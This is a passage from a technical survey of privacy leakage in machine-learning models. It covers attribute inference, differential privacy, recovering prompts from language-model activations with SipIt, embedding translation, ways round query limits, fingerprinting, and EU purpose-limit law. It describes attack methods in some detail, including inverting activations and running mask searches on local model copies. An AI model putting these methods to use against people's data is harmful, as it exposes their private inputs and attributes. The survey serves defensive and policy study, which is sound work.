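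The theorem applies again with even a tiny amount of uncertainty. If the label differs from the bit just once in a billion cases, the leakage jumps from 0 to 1 bit, because the formula depends only on whether a combination is possible. The matching "shattered" attribute has about a billion values, and seeing the bit raises the chance of guessing it from one in a billion to two in a billion. Under the theorem, this doubling counts as much as any other, but it would make no practical difference to anyone's privacy.

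Stadler and colleagues suggest that a weaker definition, covering only attributes that someone could identify efficiently, might permit a better trade-off. They note that this definition would require different mathematics and would no longer match the promise to reveal nothing else.

### Leaks in trained networks

The theorem can't identify which attribute leaks, so experiments are better evidence about the attributes people care about. Stadler and colleagues chose 12 LFWA+ attributes with fairly subjective labels and used each in turn as the main task. They gave the attacker the network's last hidden layer, the correct label and a fifth of the photographs as labelled examples. The attack model was a random forest that combined the votes of 50 decision trees. They compared this attacker with one who knew only the label.

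For every main task, the network improved predictions of at least one other attribute by a larger factor than it improved predictions for its own task. A network trained to detect smiles helped to predict whether a person was white, and one trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender. The same pattern appeared with a different network design, with earlier layers, with the gradients that people share when they train a model together, and in a network trained on 5.2 million hospital records. Censoring the attribute that leaked most did not change the pattern.

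These results show that ordinary networks reveal real attributes beyond what the label reveals. The comparison with utility is less informative, because it partly reflects how common each label is. If 80% of faces share a label, even a perfect classifier has a utility of only $\log_2(1/0.8)$, or 0.32 bits. The gain for an attribute that divides the faces evenly can be as high as 1 bit, so it can easily exceed the utility even when the network doesn't leak much.

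### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy is the best-known formal guarantee in this area, but in its usual form it protects the people in the training data. Take two datasets that differ in one person's record. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta,$$

with small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and if the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. Someone who sees the finished model then can't tell with much confidence whether a particular person's record was used. Developers usually achieve this by clipping gradients and adding noise, the same steps that gradient shaping uses against backdoors.

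The guarantee doesn't cover a new photograph that someone gives the model after training. If Ana walks through the lobby next month, her picture is in neither $D$ nor $D'$. The network may have learned from thousands of other people which features distinguish men from women, so its representation of Ana can reveal her sex even if it never trained on a picture of her. Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn such general patterns.

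Local differential privacy does cover new inputs. The phone adds noise to each representation before sending it, so that any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ could have produced the same output with similar probability:

$$\Pr[f(x) = z] \le 2^{\varepsilon} \Pr[f(x') = z]$$

Stadler and colleagues proved that a representation with this property also satisfies the least-privilege principle with $\gamma = \varepsilon$, so the same limit on utility applies. In the one-bit example, the phone could send the true bit 75% of the time and the opposite bit otherwise. The leakage would fall from 1 bit to $\log_2 1.5$, or 0.58 bits, and the chance of correctly identifying one person among 1,000 would be at most 0.15%. But the server's accuracy on the main task would fall from 90% to 70%.

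Zhao and colleagues found the same problem when they tested both kinds of differential privacy on census records and faces. The noise was either strong enough to hurt performance on the main task or too weak to hide the sensitive attribute. Methods designed to hide one named attribute gave a better balance, though their guarantees are weaker.

### Inference or imputation?

Some attribute inference may succeed without any leak from the model. Statisticians routinely use the known entries in a dataset to fill in missing ones, a practice called imputation. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, asked whether attacks on models do any more than that. Their attacker knows all but one entry in a person's record and tries to infer the missing one, with access to a model trained on such records.

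In three of the four tests, always guessing the most common value matched or beat three of the four attacks that used a model's outputs. Only the fourth attack beat this guess in every test. It did so by including imputation, and it was about as accurate as imputation without the model.

Jayaraman and Evans then studied a more worrying case, in which the attacker picks out the people most likely to have a sensitive value. They used Texas hospital records, in which 28% of patients were Hispanic. The table shows what percentage of the attacker's 100 most confident guesses were correct. Both attacks on the model also use imputation.

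| Records available to the attacker | Imputation alone | With the model's outputs | With the model's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

Access to the model's neurons roughly doubled the attacker's success rate when the attacker had only 50 records, because the model had learned patterns in the population that the attacker didn't know. Access helped little when the attacker had 5,000 records.

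Differentially private training did not stop the attack. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and 50 records, the attack using the neurons was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% before, and the model's accuracy on its main task fell from 46% to 30%. With 5,000 records, the attack worked about as well on patients outside the training data (59%) as on those inside it (62%).

Patients couldn't reliably protect themselves by withholding their records either. Jayaraman and Evans removed the 39 or so most exposed patients from the training data and trained the model again. On average, 23 of them were still exposed, and another 11 patients had become exposed.

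Researchers disagree about whether this violates privacy. One view is that learning general facts about a population is simply science, even if someone applies those facts to an individual. Jayaraman and Evans accept that releasing a model adds no risk if the attacker can make the same inference from public data. They argue that it does add risk if the population's patterns are not public, and that the harm to the person is the same in either case.

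The objection is weaker for representations of photographs, because an attacker who receives only a representation doesn't have the rest of the person's record to impute from. The fair baseline is what the attacker could infer from the main label alone. In Song and Shmatikov's experiment, where that label was gender, knowing it explained very little of the attack's success at identifying people, and imputation can't account for the rest. Imputation could still explain many smaller leaks, such as when an attractiveness label hints at gender.

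### Recovering the whole input

Attackers can sometimes recover a language model's entire input from its representations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for standard language models that process text from left to right, two different prompts almost never produce the same internal state at the last position. The probability of such a collision is zero if a developer draws the initial weights from a continuous distribution and trains by ordinary gradient descent.

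The proof relies on the network's smoothness. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on an infinitely thin set. At least one setting of the weights separates the two prompts, which rules out the first possibility, and a training step can't squeeze a spread-out range of weights onto the thin set. Each prompt therefore has its own final state, so the state reveals as much as possible, as measured by maximal leakage.

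Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering the prompt, SipIt, needs the states at every position in some layer, so the final state alone isn't enough for it. SipIt runs candidates for the first token through the model and keeps the one that produces the observed state. It then does the same for each later token in turn. Gradients guide the search, so it rarely has to try many candidates.

SipIt exactly recovered all 100 of its 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, a small model by current standards, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from each of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and weights rounded to four bits. Each search covered less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that companies should treat stored activations as if they were the user's text.

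The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round them. In practice, the differences between states were much larger than the rounding errors, and among 100,000 prompts, no two had final states close enough to count as a collision. SipIt also tolerates errors smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Stronger noise could defeat SipIt, but it might also harm the model's answers.

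*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result by sketching a proof that a model's next-token probabilities also identify the prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats recovery from the last layer as a computing problem, because there is only one correct answer and the attacker has to find it efficiently. A privacy argument that relies on the difficulty of this search holds only until someone finds a faster method.

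*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) proposes altering the activations that devices exchange when they run a language model together. It proves that the activations $A$ can't carry more information about the desired output $y$ than about the prompt $x$ ($I(A; y) \le I(A; x)$). Activations with a given level of usefulness must therefore leak at least a minimum amount of information about the prompt. Activations that leak far more than this minimum could still be made both more useful and more private.

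### Translating between encoders

Some defences assume that the attacker sees representations but can't run the encoder that produced them. Without the encoder, the attacker can't make labelled examples to train an attack model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) weakens this protection for text with vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one encoder's representations into another's without any text that both encoders have processed. Small adapter networks map both sets of representations into a shared space, where the two versions of a text end up almost in the same place.

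For one pair of encoders, the translated representations had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the second encoder's representations of the same texts. The correct text was the closest match among 8,192 texts 99% of the time. Without translation, the correct text ranked about 4,169th on average, roughly what chance would give.

An attacker with a large collection of stolen representations could therefore translate them into the representation space of their own encoder, train an attack model on that encoder, and apply it to the translated representations. The 99% figure comes from ordinary text encoders and texts from the same collection that vec2vec was trained on. Translation may work less well for image encoders, small collections, or encoders trained to hide an attribute.

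## Controlling access and use

Nobody can yet guarantee that a useful representation reveals only what its task needs, but a developer can control who sees it and how many queries they may send. These limits work even if nobody knows what the model has learned. But they depend on an honest person setting them, because a dishonest owner can remove them.

### Returning only a label

Returning only a label blocks every attack that needs the model's scores. An attacker can't match an unknown face with known ones if the model labels them all "happy". The private layer that recognised 43 road signs from ten logits would not receive those logits, and an attacker couldn't read a person's sex encoded in a smile detector's confidence score. A label can still reveal a little information, which can add up over several pictures.

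Planted tasks that use the label itself still work, including the face counter and the attacks that disguise training data. It is harder to judge the effect on Cerreta and Costa's attack, which used a mask to make an image filter sort faces by ethnicity. They describe their digit classifier as returning only labels, but the formula that guides their search uses the model's confidence in each label. With labels alone, an attacker could still rate a mask by the share of sample faces it sorts correctly, which is a coarser signal but probably good enough to guide a search. An attacker who already has the mask needs only labels to use it.

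Cerreta and Costa suggest that calibrating the scores might weaken the attack, though they didn't test this. The usual method divides every logit by the same number $T$ before applying softmax. With two labels, the scores then satisfy

$$\log \frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{T},$$

so an attacker who sees exact scores can still recover the difference between the logits, up to a constant factor. Rounding the scores would remove more information.

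Hiding confidence scores makes a model less useful to honest users. Without them, a doctor can't tell a confident diagnosis from a near tie, and a website can't choose how cautious its image filter should be.

### Limiting queries

Each round of Cerreta and Costa's search tests 32 masks on 800 faces, which takes 25,600 queries. If a service allowed 1,000 queries a day per account, a search of ten million queries would take 27 years with one account. An attacker with 1,000 accounts would need ten days, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to get.

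A service can also look for suspicious patterns, such as clusters of near-identical queries. Cerreta and Costa mention Blacklight, a detector that finds these clusters by comparing hashes (short codes computed from the inputs). Their search normally keeps a face for at least 50 rounds, so the service would receive the same face about 1,600 times under different masks. But the masks change large regions of the picture, and nobody has tested whether Blacklight would detect the copies.

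Neither measure is very effective against attacks that need few queries. Matching scores takes one query for each known person and one for each unknown face, and a planted task takes one per picture. The 2020 attack that reprogrammed commercial content filters used at most 24,000 queries, which one account could make in 24 days at the same limit. Attackers can also search for a mask without querying the service. The filter that Cerreta and Costa attacked is available from a public model repository, so someone could find a mask on their own copy and then use it on a service that runs the same model.

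The service could try to disrupt the mask by altering each picture slightly before passing it to the model. In Cerreta and Costa's tests, shifting the face by a few pixels was the most disruptive change, and it lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points. They tested only mild, fixed changes, so stronger or random ones might work better.

### Keeping the input private

Running the whole model on the phone can protect a person from the service itself. If the phone sends only the label, the server's operator has no representation from which to infer race or identity. However, anyone with the app has all the weights and can repurpose a copy. The phone also has to do all the computation, and developers often split a model between phone and server to avoid this. The protection fails if the app sends back scores in which the supplier has hidden a second answer.

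Cryptography lets a server run the model without seeing the picture. One method uses two servers that must not cooperate. The phone splits each pixel value $x$ into a random number $r$ and the remainder $x - r$, and sends one part to each server. (The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit, so the remainder looks random too.) Each server multiplies its part by the weight $w$, and the two results add up to the right answer:

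$$wr + w(x - r) = wx$$

This works for the sums in a layer but not for non-linear functions such as ReLU. For those, the servers have to exchange messages at every layer, which slows the model down.

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which adds and multiplies encrypted numbers without having the key. It takes orders of magnitude more computation than running the model normally, and developers often have to replace ReLU with a function made of additions and multiplications. Most practical schemes also rely on lattices with extra algebraic structure, the kind that Anthropic's quantum attack of November 2026 targets, so their long-term security is now less certain.

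Both methods stop the operator from reading the picture, the representation and the scores. The user who receives the answer can still match scores or search for a mask. The methods also make that user harder to catch, because a service that can't read the queries can't easily check them for near-duplicates.

Secure hardware needs much less computation, because the chip computes on ordinary numbers inside a part of memory that the machine's operator can't read. Before sending a picture, the phone requests a signed hash of the program and model the chip is running. The user has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips by measuring side effects such as timing. The hash also identifies the model without showing what it can do, so a face counter running inside the chip would still name people when the pixel was off.

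### When the owner misuses the model

Ghorbel and colleagues imagine an authority that uses an emotion-recognition model to track a minority. This is the hardest case to guard against, because the authority owns the computers, holds the keys and decides what the system returns, so it can undo any of these protections.

A vendor could keep some control by supplying the model only inside secure hardware that returns labels, so the authority would never see the features it needs for matching. But the authority would still have the video and could run a different model on it.

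### Tracing a model's origin

Provenance measures record how a model was made. A developer can sign the training code and data so a customer can detect later changes. An auditor can also repeat the training with the same code, data and random numbers, then compare the weights. This would expose a vendor who secretly added examples or altered the loss, if the auditor had also checked the original code and data. Repeating the training takes as much computation as the original run. Chips that add numbers in a different order also produce small rounding differences, which can grow during training, so the developer has to fix the order.

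Even a perfect record of the training does not show latent tasks or what people do with the model later. Fingerprints can provide some evidence of later use. UniReFP, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2026, is meant to show that a suspect model contains an encoder from the owner's model, even if a thief has replaced the final layers and changed the form of the output.

The owner starts with 100 ordinary pictures in ten groups of ten. For each group, the method picks five classes at random, such as "dog" and "bicycle", and adjusts the pictures slightly until the owner's model reports those classes in all ten. (If the owner's model isn't a classifier, the owner first adds a classification layer to its encoder.) The adjustment minimises

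$$L = L_{answers} + L_{features} - L_{spread} + 0.001\, L_{size}.$$

The first two terms are small when the owner's model gives the group the same answers and similar internal features. $L_{spread}$ is large when independently trained models give the group varied answers, and $L_{size}$ measures how much the pictures have changed.

To test a suspect model, the owner submits the pictures and reduces each output to a list of the classes it contains, so outlines of a dog and a bicycle become "dog, bicycle". The owner then measures how well the lists within each group agree, on a scale from 0 for no classes in common to 1 for identical lists. "Dog, bicycle" and "dog, person" score 0.5. If the average over all groups is at least 0.5, the method classifies the suspect model as stolen.

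Geng and colleagues tested this on models that name objects, draw boxes around them or outline them, and re-purposed each kind of model for the other two tasks. With three datasets, this gave 18 cases, each with 50 re-purposed and 50 independent models. The AUROC, here the chance that a re-purposed model scores higher than an independent one, was above 0.8 in every case and at least 0.97 in 13 of them. The AUROC fell as low as 0.735 when the thief removed 70% of the encoder's weights before re-purposing the model and then pruned and fine-tuned the result.

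The method mostly fails if the thief trains a new network to imitate the stolen one. In that case, the AUROC for classifiers was between 0.445 and 0.559, about the same as guessing.

Every test kept the same classes of object, so the results don't show whether UniReFP would detect a gender classifier that someone had repurposed to recognise identity. It might, because it compares a model's answers with each other rather than with a fixed list. The reverse change would be harder to detect, because an unrelated model with only two labels would give matching answers on about half of the pairs by chance, which is already near the threshold.

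A vendor whose licence forbids identifying people could use such a fingerprint as evidence of a breach. But the vendor would need to query the suspect model, which an authority would be unlikely to allow. The vendor would also find nothing if the attacker left the model unchanged and only compared its scores.

### Purpose limits in data protection law

According to Song and Shmatikov, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to disclose every purpose for which they collect data and to get people's consent. But because of overlearning, nobody can list everything a model has learned, so nobody can disclose it or ask for consent to it. Song and Shmatikov conclude that regulators should govern how people apply models, while accepting that the models may still recognise sensitive attributes.

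This overstates the role of consent, which is one of several legal grounds for using personal data. The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation is close to what they propose. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use the data in incompatible ways. A building manager who collected pictures to count visitors would need a separate justification for identifying them, whichever model was used. The principle applies less clearly to the model's weights, which may not count as personal data.

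The GDPR prohibits organisations from processing sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, unless the person explicitly consents or another exception applies. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes a ruling against Meta in which the EU's Court of Justice held that processing counts as sensitive if it allows such information to be revealed. Taken literally, this could cover any face encoder whose representations reveal race, even if nobody looks for it. Organisations would then need to know what their models reveal, which is the problem Song and Shmatikov started with.

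### The EU's biometric rules

The EU's AI Act directly regulates some uses of biometric data. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices. Two of them are sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics and, with some exceptions, live remote identification by police in public places. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

The ban on sorting covers systems that infer an individual's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. FPF stresses that the ban depends on the intended inference, so analysing biometric data alone does not trigger it. It is therefore legal to have an encoder that happens to reveal race, but generally illegal to use it to sort people by race. Song and Shmatikov wanted this kind of rule.

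The Act classes other biometric uses as high-risk, including remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting by sensitive attributes. These uses are legal but must meet extra requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the EU postponed these requirements partly because technical standards were late, and they now apply from 2 December 2027.

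The table gives examples from FPF and from the European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of guidance on high-risk systems.

| Use | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Counting people with thermal cameras | Not high-risk |
| Inferring age or gender from faces | Usually not high-risk |
| Inferring airport passengers' ethnic origin from their faces or gait | High-risk |
| Inferring race from a voice | Banned |
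| Sorting people by skin or eye colour | Outside the ban |

The boundaries are hard to apply to second tasks. Cerreta and Costa's masked filter may respond mainly to the brightness of a face, and so sort people by skin colour. But its user wants to know whether those people are black or white, and if the law goes by what the user intends to infer, the ban probably applies. It is also unclear why inferring ethnic origin at an airport is classed only as high-risk, while inferring race is banned.

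In the Commission's examples of remote identification, a system compares a person with a reference database. The face counter has no separate database, because training stored the information it needs about the four people in its weights. But the Commission accepts that a database can be a "transformation" of biometric templates, so the weights might qualify as one.

Under the version of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 25*, current in July 2026, anyone who turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose also takes on the legal duties of its provider. The original vendor must then help them, including by disclosing known limitations and failures, unless it has clearly stated, for example in the manual, that customers must not put the system to high-risk use. The article is less clear about the authority with the emotion recogniser, because that system is already high-risk and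 the authority doesn't alter it.

### Are purpose limits enough?

The main argument for purpose limits is that they don't require anyone to know what a model has learned. A rule against identifying people in a lobby covers both planted and latent tasks, and still applies if the attacker switches to another model. It also binds the owner, whom technical restrictions can't stop. A ban on models that can infer race or identity would be much broader. If overlearning is unavoidable for some tasks, such a ban could outlaw most useful face models, including those that nobody misuses.

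The most serious objection is that inspecting a model can fail to reveal misuse. An emotion recogniser has the same weights whether its owner uses it to read emotions or to identify people by matching its scores to names, so an inspector would have to examine the surrounding software, the stored data and the decisions people make with the results. Enforcement of the AI Act has also been slow to start. About a year after the first bans took effect, FPF found that no authority had announced any action under them. In a 2026 report, the European Commission noted that countries were still choosing the responsible authorities, and that the rules for enforcing the bans would apply only from August 2026.

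A purpose can also be hard to identify, especially for general-purpose systems, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out. A new use of a gender classifier can be judged against its main task, but an encoder that thousands of developers build on has no obvious main task. Regulators could avoid this problem by banning a whole activity. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human features in public places. Inspectors would then not have to prove what someone meant to infer, but the ban would also rule out many harmless uses.

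Purpose limits give vendors little reason to reduce what their models reveal, because the person who re-purposes a model carries most of the responsibility. By contrast, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act that restricts what providers may supply. The ban covers AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and has applied since 2 December 2026. Providers may not supply systems intended for this purpose. They also may not supply systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images, unless they have taken reasonable safety measures. The regulation still allows developers to build the underlying capability, and it restricts users only according to their purpose.

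A similar rule for biometric inference could make a vendor responsible for selling a face model that was much wider than its task needed, or that returned logits when a label would do. Published research makes it easy to foresee that someone will use a face model to identify people. The rule would be less effective against second tasks nobody has thought of yet.
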